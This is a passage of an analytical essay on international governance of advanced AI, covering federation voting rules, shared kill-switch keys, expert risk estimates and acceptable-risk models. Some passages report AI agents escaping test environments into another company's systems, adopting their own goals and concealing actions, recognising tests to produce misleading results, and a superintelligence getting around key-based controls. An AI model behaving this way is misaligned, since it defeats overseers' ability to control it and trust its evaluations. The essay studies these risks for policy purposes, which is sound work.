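Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote among those able to carry out the project, but they note that some parties lack the means precisely because they judged the project a bad idea and never developed them. Leaving these parties out biases the vote in favour of the project. This electorate also leaves out people who would suffer the consequences. However, they see a case for excluding a country that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result.

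Votes in proportion to investment bias the result in the same direction, since countries that think a project reckless are unlikely to put money into it. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI uses this system. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the eight other founders would hold 15% between them, and 10% would be reserved for countries outside the project. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, though only countries could vote.

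An ordinary decision takes a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block one alone. A major decision takes two thirds of the votes and, according to Forethought's summary of the plan, the agreement of two thirds of the founders. That is six of the nine, so any four could block it, for example Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands. The draft treaty in the appendix omits the founders' condition. Without it, the United States would need only about another 15% of the votes, which it could get from outside investors even if all eight other founders objected.

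Even that may overstate what the United States would need. The plan gives it 52% of the votes, as if every share carried one, but companies' shares don't, and the 23% would go on sale in stages. If the treaty counts only votes that somebody can cast, the American share rises:

| Shares that carry votes | United States' share of the votes |
|---|---|
| All of them | 52% |
| All except the 10% for countries outside the project | 58% |
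| The founders' and the 10%, before any others are sold | 68% |
| The founders' only | 78% |

In the last two cases, the United States would have two thirds of the votes by itself. Under the draft treaty, it could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. A federation that adopted weighted votes would have to specify what quantity the percentages are based on and keep the founders' condition.

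The plan's lists of major decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting the basic principles it has to follow, but not starting a training run. A general policy on scaling up would need two thirds of the votes. Unless that policy said otherwise, though, the United States could apparently start a particular run by itself. Accidents can happen during training and testing, so the decision to start a run needs a strict rule more than any other.

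A federation also has to settle which decisions are major. The UN Security Council has had a similar problem because its permanent members can't veto procedural matters. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* describes early disagreements over what counted as procedural. In 1949 the General Assembly recommended a detailed list. A federation could write its own list into the treaty and treat every doubtful case as major.

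### What the EU and the Security Council do differently

The EU adopts about 80% of its laws by qualified majority, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. At least 55% of member states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the population. The population condition doesn't apply if fewer than four states vote against, so no single state, however large, has a veto over these laws.

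If the nine founders of Intelsat for AGI used this rule, approval would require five countries that together have 65% of the group's population. The United States, with roughly 45% of that population, would need four partners to pass a proposal and three to block one. Its allies would have far more influence than under the original plan, which is also why an American government might refuse to join.

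The threshold in the EU rises to 72% of states if the proposal doesn't come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief. A federation could similarly require more votes for a project that its own technical staff had not recommended. EU states can also delay a decision without vetoing it. According to CVCE, an archive on European integration, a group just over half the size of a blocking minority can have a vote postponed while the Council looks for a solution. This would suit a decision to start training, where a few months' delay does relatively little harm, but it would be dangerous for a decision to stop training.

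In the Security Council, a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto it. If each of these five had an independent 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a good resolution, about 41% of good resolutions would be blocked. They also use the veto to protect their own interests. In a federation, a veto over stopping work would be worse than a veto over starting it, because a powerful member could keep its own project running against everyone else's wishes.

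The United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains that a permanent member of the Security Council can abstain and let a resolution pass, whereas in the EU an abstention counts as a vote against. The EU's rule seems better for deciding whether to permit very capable AI, since a delegate who doesn't know whether a project is safe shouldn't make it easier to approve by abstaining. The UN Charter also requires a country to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party. A licensing authority could apply the same rule to the applicant's home country, but a joint project can't easily do so, because all the voters are investors.

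### Could the first AGI project become a world government?

Voting rules restrain a central authority only as long as it needs the member countries that vote. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. It assumes that alignment succeeds and that the project's governing board has the final say over the AGI's goals. In this scenario, the AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows. The project could then use superintelligence to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. Other countries would have only as much power as the project chose to give them.

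Each step could fail. If alignment doesn't work, the board won't control the AI. Shortages of chips, energy or experimental data might slow progress and let competitors catch up. The project might depend on suppliers who can withhold what it needs. Other countries might threaten war before the lead became decisive. Forethought calls the scenario speculative but thinks the evidence can't rule it out, and MacAskill now gives more weight to a fairly muted acceleration than he once did. Still, if alignment, rapid progress, independence from suppliers and the failure of other countries to react each had an even chance, given the ones before, the outcome would have about a 6% chance, which is high for something that might be permanent.

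According to Forethought, a company is the least likely developer to end up ruling everybody else, because its government can watch it and seize control. A group of governments is harder to stop than one government, since it has more military power and may include the whole supply chain for chips. Cooperation therefore reduces the chance that one country will rule the others, but increases the chance that the project as a whole could rule everybody else.

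Forethought still prefers several governments to one, because they can restrain each other. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian aims, and that $n$ leaders would have to conspire to take over the project. The chance that all of them have such aims is $0.2^n$, which is 0.16% for four leaders.

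The number $n$ depends on the voting rules. For ordinary decisions in Intelsat for AGI it is one, because the United States has a majority, so the model gives a risk of 20%. For major decisions with the founders' condition it is six, which gives 0.006%. These figures again assume that the members' risks are independent. A reader who calls himself Ebenezer Dukakis objected that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their own compatriots, so the same political movement could win power in several member states at once. If there were a 5% chance of this happening in all of them, adding members could not reduce the risk below 5%.

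MacAskill and Hadshar would admit only democracies at first. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought it would be good for their country to be governed by a strong leader or by the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. They also argue that going from one ruler to representing 100 million people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one. But counting in orders of magnitude makes leaving out more than 7 billion people look minor, and those people would have good reason to disagree.

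A takeover could also come from within a member government. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, only a few congressional leaders knew of the work. Bostrom notes that even the vice president, Harry Truman, didn't know of it until President Roosevelt died. He also points out that AGI could automate policing, propaganda and military work. A would-be dictator has always needed many people to do these jobs, and some of them might refuse.

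A central authority is much less dangerous if it doesn't build AI itself. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an article on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, argues that a ban would add little to the power of states, which already prohibit chemical weapons and much else. The ban they want would also stop governments from building superintelligence. They believe enforcement need not intrude on ordinary life while frontier training takes huge numbers of specialised chips, but warn that if chips and methods keep improving, a laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years. If the authority then had to inspect laptops, it would be much more frightening.

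### Do the proposed limits work?

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes that the first treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" be temporary, with a deadline for replacing it, because nobody yet knows how to design a government for the world after AGI, and people will do better with more time and AI's help. The original Intelsat also began under a temporary agreement, and the United States gave up some of its dominance, but a satellite network could not have helped it refuse. Forethought chose this precedent because it expects AGI to be mainly commercial, and the precedent is weakest if AGI brings overwhelming military power. The draft treaty also sets no penalty for missing the deadline. A stronger version would end the project's permission to train and run its models on that date unless the members had agreed on a replacement treaty.

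After AGI, a country might be able to increase its population very quickly, especially if digital minds count as citizens. If votes were proportional to population, the fastest-growing country could take over, so Forethought would fix each country's vote weight in advance. It rejects one vote per country because people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power as an American. It admits that fixed weights could become badly disproportionate over time. A federation could revise them on set dates using a population count that no member can inflate, but it would first have to agree on who counts as a person.

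Other limits rely on technology. Intelsat for AGI would put half its computing power outside the United States and install kill switches in its data centres, to which the leaders of all the founding countries would have access. If any one of them could use the switch alone, the pessimist's version of the unilateralist's curse would return. Bostrom suggests a more flexible design, in which $M$ countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres. The machines run only while they receive at least $N$ messages, so it takes

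$$M - N + 1$$

countries to stop them. With nine countries and $N = 4$, any six can do so; with $N = 6$, any four can. A host country couldn't escape by cutting the connection, because silence also stops the machines. However, it has physical possession of the chips and might remove the mechanism or copy the model to other machines. Bostrom proposes the keys to protect investors against seizure. If the federation also wanted to use them in an accident, it would probably want a lower number of countries to be enough.

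MacAskill would also divide custody of the model. The project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the founders, six of whom would have to cooperate to decrypt them. One way is to choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and give each founder a different point on the curve. Six points determine the curve, while five reveal nothing about the key. This protects a stored model well, but using the model requires decrypting it in a data centre, where the host might copy it. Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible" to the proposal.

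Courts could settle disputes over votes, licences and the terms of the treaty. Bostrom mentions that if an American AGI company was a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to a public mission, foreign governments could sue it in American courts for neglecting that mission. Treaties could give them further remedies. Legal remedies are useful against an ordinary breach by a government that obeys its judges, but they would do little against a government that had decided to seize the project. A two-year lawsuit might also end after the transition from AGI to superintelligence was already over.

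Of these limits, the shared keys do the most to keep power outside the project, because they don't depend on the project obeying anyone. But they have to be in place before training starts, because a project that already has a superintelligence might find a way around them or persuade enough key holders to let it continue.

### Several projects instead of one

Some people prefer several competing projects to relying on limits of this kind. No project could then easily dominate the others, and the capture of one board or the theft of one model would not determine the world's future. Bostrom, who takes no side, adds that competition usually brings faster progress and lower prices if AGI is an ordinary technology. His model of privately owned companies also separates the developer from the government, so each can check the other.

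The reply is that competition leaves less time to be careful and gives more developers the chance to mistake a disastrous step for a safe one, which is the unilateralist's curse again. Competition doesn't guarantee a balance of power either, since one company might pull far ahead of the rest.

Which danger is greater depends mostly on how fast AI improves and how hard alignment is. If progress is gradual and alignment fairly easy, several projects are safer than one, because the main risk is that somebody abuses a monopoly. If a small lead can become decisive within months, several projects may race and still end up as one.

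A federation could also license two or three projects in different member states and give a qualified majority the power to halt all of them at once. The central authority would then own neither the chips nor the weights, so it would have little means of seizing power. It could still make the developers wait for each other at hold points, which would reduce the pressure to race. But it would have to stop developers from secretly working past a hold point, and it would have no power over a competitor outside the federation.

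## Getting a risk estimate from experts and judging it

Before the members of a federation vote on whether to build very capable AI, they need experts to estimate how dangerous it is. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had to answer a similar question about the atomic bomb in secret, during a war, and with very little data.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe dismissed the idea at once, but the bomb project had it checked. Emil Konopinski did much of the work and wrote it up with C. Marvin and Teller in report LA-602.

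"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" was written in 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded. It compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the report assumed a rate that was almost certainly too high. Even then, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. At the worst temperature, losses were still about 1.6 times gains, and only a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres could heat enough air to that temperature. The report concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely to start, but still recommended more work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support.

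The risk that the project's leaders would have accepted is less clear. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a remark by Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. But the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, wrote that he would have stopped the work only if the chance of that was above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. There are good reasons to doubt her account. LA-602 compares amounts of energy and contains no probability. Bethe said in a 1991 interview, which the user undefined314 quotes on Physics Forums, that Konopinski had shown it was "incredibly impossible" to ignite the atmosphere, which is an unlikely way to describe a chance of just under three in a million.

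Whatever the threshold was, only people inside the secret programme had a say in it. The Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences notes that the report was classified. Nobody consulted the public or the other countries that shared the atmosphere.

LA-602 was right, but weapons designers later got a calculation wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) traces the error to lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel. The designers had treated it as inert, but neutrons from the explosion split it and made more fuel for fusion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

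Konopinski's team assumed the worst about every quantity they knew to be uncertain. This is good practice, but it doesn't protect against a reaction that nobody thought to include.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Any report that puts the risk of a catastrophe very low could contain a mistake like Castle Bravo's. Ord and colleagues point out that the figure in such a report is only the risk if its argument is sound. Call the stated risk $r$, the chance that the argument is flawed $f$, and the risk of catastrophe if it is flawed $u$. The total risk is

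$$r\,(1 - f) + u f.$$

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A delegate thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 100 chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 10^{-5},$$

or about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the answer would hardly change if the report had called the catastrophe impossible. The delegate should therefore spend little time on the one in a billion and a lot on how the argument could be wrong.

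One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the best ones, and journals don't retract every flawed paper. Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into three kinds. The background theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, partly because nobody yet knew about radioactive heat. The theory may be right but the model too narrow, as with Castle Bravo. Or the calculation may contain a slip, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

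A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than stated, but there is almost no room below one in a billion. The same reasoning weakens arguments that catastrophe is nearly certain. If an argument like MIRI's implied a 99% risk, and a delegate thought it had a 30% chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be 10% if it was, the total would be about 72%, which is lower but still high.

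A bigger weakness is that nobody knows the risk of catastrophe if the applicant's argument is flawed, so a delegate can get a high or low answer by choosing this number. The formula is more useful for working out what an applicant would have to show. If the federation would accept a risk of one in a million, and the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000, the applicant needs a separate reason to think that the chance of catastrophe would be at most one in 1,000 even if its main argument failed.

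### What happened with the colliders

Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State and CERN both had to respond to fears that their particle colliders would destroy the Earth. For example, a collision might create a black hole or strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could turn ordinary matter into more of itself. The physicists' main reply was that cosmic rays have always struck the Moon and the stars, often with more energy than any collider produces, without destroying them.

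An influential analysis for Brookhaven used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of its collider producing dangerous strange matter below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, there was a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The analysis relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of low risk, but that evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden any danger, but Brookhaven could not have known that when it switched the collider on.

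CERN had a stronger argument that its Large Hadron Collider was safe. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons not to worry about black holes, each needed only if the ones before it failed. Tiny black holes should evaporate immediately. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays and survived. If they somehow lost their charge, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than it will naturally last, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

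Separate arguments can reduce the estimated risk a great deal. In the example above, a second argument as reliable as the first, and completely independent of it, would cut the total from one in 100,000 to about one in 90 million. But if there is a 10% chance that whatever spoiled the first argument also spoiled the second, the total falls only to about one in a million.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once said in a talk that the probability of disaster was less than $10^{-40}$. Nobody can be that sure that a physics paper has no mistake in it, though he may well have been right about black holes. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, CERN would need to show that the risk of losing the Earth given a flaw was below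 0.15%. They did not think that anybody had shown this, and wanted a further review that included people from outside physics. CERN went ahead, and the collider has done no harm since, although by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning this is weaker evidence of safety than we would like.

### What AI researchers say

For AI, experts' own estimates are mostly so high that the chance of a flaw in the argument makes little difference to them. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the responses. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly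 permanent and severe loss of power, was 10%. A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

The 2023 survey had a 10% response rate, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey assigned its questions at random and that nearly every participant received one about extinction. People therefore couldn't seek out that question, but they could still ignore the invitation. The sample also probably contains too few employees of the leading companies, because they publish less than they used to.

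Other groups give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk* describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports one by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports a poll by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. The table also includes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI specialists with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

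| Who answered | What they estimated | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 answers) | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power, with no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (from a sample of 1,580) | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | The same, if AI advances "unimpeded" | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 | From low to 60–80%; some said nobody knows enough to estimate it |
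| More than 270 AI experts (MIT) | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |
| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |

The Harvard figures show how much an estimate depends on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives self-selection as a likely reason why the audience's median was about ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The tournament's figures are the most out of date because it predates ChatGPT's release.

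A high risk estimate doesn't settle what people want to do about the risk. When AI Impacts asked researchers which speed of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have changed, but people may also answer differently when asked about stopping. Researchers can also think a risk is substantial but worry more about something else. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) describes a survey of over 4,000 AI researchers. According to Portfolio, only 3% of them named existential risk as their main concern.

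### Why they disagree, and what to ask them instead

Some of the disagreement comes from wording. In the same AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but those asked when machines could take over every occupation gave 2098. These questions sound nearly equivalent, so answers about something as vague as a "loss of power" may depend at least as much on wording.

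There is also little data that could bring the experts' estimates closer together. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10% chance that AI kills everybody within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

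The experts also make different assumptions about what governments will do. A reader of Hanania's newsletter pointed out that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. A federation would make a serious mistake if it cited their low estimates as a reason not to restrict the technology, because those estimates assume that governments will restrict it.

Another reader noted that some of the optimism comes from people who doubt that AI will ever become superhuman. Suppose an expert puts the total risk at 10%, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that anybody builds superintelligence and sees no danger if nobody does. The expert's estimate of the risk if somebody does build it is then 20%, which is the figure delegates need when deciding whether to permit it.

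More precisely, they need

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{permit}) - P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{refuse})$$

for the particular system in front of them. None of the surveys asks for this. If a developer outside the federation would build much the same system a few months later, the difference could be small even when both probabilities are large. An authority should therefore ask its advisers for both figures, and for what they assume about everyone else.

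The authority should also ask for every adviser's estimate, not only the median. If the median is 10%, an estimate of 90% affects it no more than one of 11% does. If the authority has no reason to trust one adviser more than another, the mean is a better guide to expected harm. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the risk was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

These numbers will still be rough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is normal in risk management, where probabilities often come from contested expert judgement, and that there is no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice. An authority that rejects the estimates as unscientific will still have to decide, and will probably use its own guess without writing it down.

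### A panel that reports what its members agree on

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is the nearest thing to an official adviser for the whole world. The General Assembly created it in 2025, and it published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. Its 40 members don't represent their governments, and its mandate allows it to inform policy but not to recommend any.

The panel found that no reliable method exists for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that there is growing evidence of agents violating their instructions. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. Most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves.

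The panel gave a stronger warning in September. After examining the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems that summer, it concluded that the traditional way of safeguarding AI is "unravelling", according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel was less troubled by the obvious explanation, that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, than by the possibility that current training methods lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

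This is useful advice, but a licensing authority would need more. The report's executive summary says that catastrophic outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). That makes the findings hard to dismiss, but if ten of the 40 members had good reasons to expect a disaster, or to think the danger exaggerated, readers might never learn of it.

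A federation could also consult the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). According to the report, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers to it, while independent experts had full control of the text. This is a good way to involve governments without letting them edit the scientific findings. But Bengio also chairs that report, so delegates should not count agreement between the two bodies as two fully independent opinions.

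### Running a review that can find mistakes

A developer that applies to build very capable AI will probably submit a safety case with a reassuring conclusion. Its staff will often understand the system best, so the authority can't exclude them, but it can have them explain the system and answer questions while other people estimate the risk. The authority should choose and pay these reviewers, who should not hold shares in the developer or expect to work for it. They also need enough access to repeat the important tests, since Ord and colleagues consider replication the most effective way to remove errors.

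Each reviewer should write down an estimate and the reasons for it before seeing anyone else's. The authority should then publish every estimate with its reasons, including the dissents, though it can withhold details that would help somebody build a weapon. Officials may still override a dissent, but there will be a public record that they were warned.

The authority also needs a second team to look for flaws. Ord and colleagues suggest that a blue team make an objective assessment while a red team tries to demonstrate a danger, and that the two then criticise each other's work over several rounds. They believe methods like this could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, which seems optimistic for a red team alone. If a red team would catch 80% of serious flaws and finds none, a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw falls only to about one in 5,000. The team would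 have to catch 99.9% of serious flaws to make that chance 1,000 times smaller.

They also suggest testing an argument on small accidents. If a developer's argument implies that agents will almost never escape from a test environment, reviewers can compare this with the record, which has been poor since the summer of 2026. Reviewers have to be careful with tests that went well, though, because an AI system, unlike nitrogen, may behave differently when it is being measured. The UN panel warns that leading AI systems are getting better at recognising tests and can produce misleading results.

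Outsiders can see some signs that a developer or a government has captured the review. The sponsor picks the reviewers, or announces the launch date before they finish. The red team reports to the manager whose project it is attacking. The final risk estimate is far smaller than any plausible chance of a mistake in the argument behind it, or it falls after the sponsor complains, though nobody can point to new evidence.

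Suspicious agreement is another sign. A quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the risk at 1% or less. If an authority picked eight of them at random, the chance that all eight would come from that quarter is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^8 \approx \frac{1}{65{,}000}.$$

A panel of eight who all say 25% or more would be just as odd. The reviewers might have a good reason to differ from the survey, because they studied one system and its safeguards, while the survey asked about AI in general. To check this, the authority can record their estimates before they open the file. A reviewer who starts at 15% and ends at 1% should be able to name the evidence that changed their estimate.

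## Setting the acceptable risk and deciding when to wait

Experts can estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but the federation needs an acceptance criterion to decide whether the benefits justify the risk. The criterion can be a fixed limit on risk, a comparison of expected gains and losses, or a requirement that scientists and the public agree before the work proceeds. It also has to account for the option of waiting, because a federation that rejects a 10% risk today might be able to build the same system at a 4% risk in a few years.

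### A fixed ceiling

Nuclear regulators commonly aim for less than one chance in 10,000 a year that an accident badly damages a reactor's core. An applicant can't get around a limit like this by promising larger benefits. But the limit has to depend on how bad the accident would be. If each of the world's roughly 400 reactors had a risk of exactly one in 10,000, a core would be badly damaged about every 25 years, which is bad but survivable. A one in 10,000 chance of killing all 8.2 billion people means 820,000 expected deaths. Reducing that to 1,000, the figure Ord and colleagues used in their calculation about CERN's collider, would require a limit of about one in 8 million. Nobody could show today that a superintelligence met that limit, so in practice it would ban building one.

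The authority also needs to specify what a risk ceiling covers. If it accepts a 1% risk from each training run and permits 20 of them, the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is about 18%. Developers could also stay below the ceiling by splitting one dangerous project into several applications. A better rule would cap the total risk, for instance at 1% for everything the authority permits in a decade, and subtract the risk of each permission from what remains.

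A ceiling on risk doesn't account for what would be lost by refusing to build a system. A 0.5% risk of extinction would be absurd to accept for a better advertising system, but might be worth accepting for a system that prevented a more likely disaster.

### A condition of consent

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, they include five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and politicians and other public figures from both left and right.

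The argument for such a condition is that a few companies choose the risk but everyone bears it. The institute also has some evidence of what the public wants from its own poll of Americans. Futurism's *Steves Unite* reports that about 64% said nobody should build superintelligence until it is proved safe or controllable, and only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. But a campaign group commissioned the poll, which covered only one country.

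The Statement defines neither of its conditions, which is reasonable in a one-sentence text but not in a law. If consensus means that 90% of AI researchers put the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 1% or less, the latest AI Impacts survey suggests that it is a long way off. If it means that half of them put the risk at 10% or less, it arguably exists already. An official who could choose the definition after seeing the survey could therefore decide whether the condition had been met.

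Public support raises a similar problem. Most people across the federation might support building very capable AI while majorities in several member states oppose it, and a federation-wide majority doesn't measure support in other countries, whose people would share the danger. People also can't consent to a risk without some idea of its size. Consent therefore works best as an additional condition that the federation applies after its reviewers publish their estimates of the risk.

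### How much risk is wealth worth?

To compare gains with losses, the federation has to put lives and living standards on the same scale. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, does this with a simple model. Each year of using advanced AI raises everybody's consumption by a proportion $g$ and carries a probability $\delta$ of human extinction. Let $v$ be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Using the AI for another year is worth it as long as

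$$\delta v < g.$$

Americans' choices about risk and money imply that a year of life is worth about \$250,000, and their average consumption is about \$40,000 a year, so the ratio $v$ is about 6. If AI brought growth of 10% a year, five times the American average, society should start using it only if the yearly risk of extinction was below about 1.7%.

At 1% it should start, but also stop at some point. As people get richer, another year of life becomes worth more to them compared with another rise in spending. Once $v$ reaches 10, the risk is no longer worth it. How soon this happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. Jones describes the wellbeing that a person gets from consumption $c$ in a year as

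$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

or $\bar{u} + \ln c$ if $\gamma = 1$. The constant $\bar{u}$ makes being alive better than being dead. With $\gamma = 1$, every doubling of consumption adds as much wellbeing as the doubling before it. With $\gamma = 2$ it adds half as much, and with $\gamma = 3$ a quarter. The table shows what this does to the answer when the yearly risk is 1%.

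| $\gamma$ | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Two people who agree about the danger could accept risks as different as 2% and 33% solely because they disagree about how much people benefit from being very rich.

Even unlimited wealth makes little difference if $\gamma$ is 2 or more. With $\gamma = 2$ and today's consumption set to 1, a year of life is now worth 6 units of wellbeing and can never be worth more than 7. Someone who would otherwise stay at today's standard of living forever should therefore accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth. At Jones's discount rate, ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of that gain anyway, so the limit falls to one in 14, or about 7%.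 With $\gamma = 3$ and the same growth, the limit is 2.6%.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than faster growth does. Suppose AI brings growth of 10% and also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. With $\gamma = 2$, the highest one-off risk worth taking rises from 4.9% to 29%, and with $\gamma = 3$ it rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. Extra consumption is worth less and less to people who already have plenty, but extra years don't lose value in this way. In Jones's model, halving the death rate makes the future about a third more valuable, which justifies accepting up to about a one-in-four chance of losing it.

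A federation shouldn't copy these percentages into its law. Jones says he made up the yearly extinction risks for illustration. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people would disagree, and their view would lower the limits. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* points to another assumption, that society can decide about AI collectively, which the federation would exist partly to make possible.

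Giving the future more weight doesn't always lead to more caution in the model. If AI brings unlimited wealth but no longer lives, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% with $\gamma = 2$. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%. One reason is that Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. With a fixed number of births, no discounting and a doubling of lifespans, he gets an acceptable risk of 50%. But these figures compare using AI now with never using it. Future generations could also have the longer lives if the federation waited until the AI was safer, and Jones agrees that waiting may then be better. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he corrected an error in the code, after which pausing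 was the best choice in some cases where it hadn't been before. An authority that relies on a model like this should publish the code.

### The case against a long delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the best-developed argument against a long wait. He thinks building superintelligence is more like a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette, a common comparison. About 170,000 people die every day, and everybody now alive is on course to die too. A superintelligence that does what people want could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

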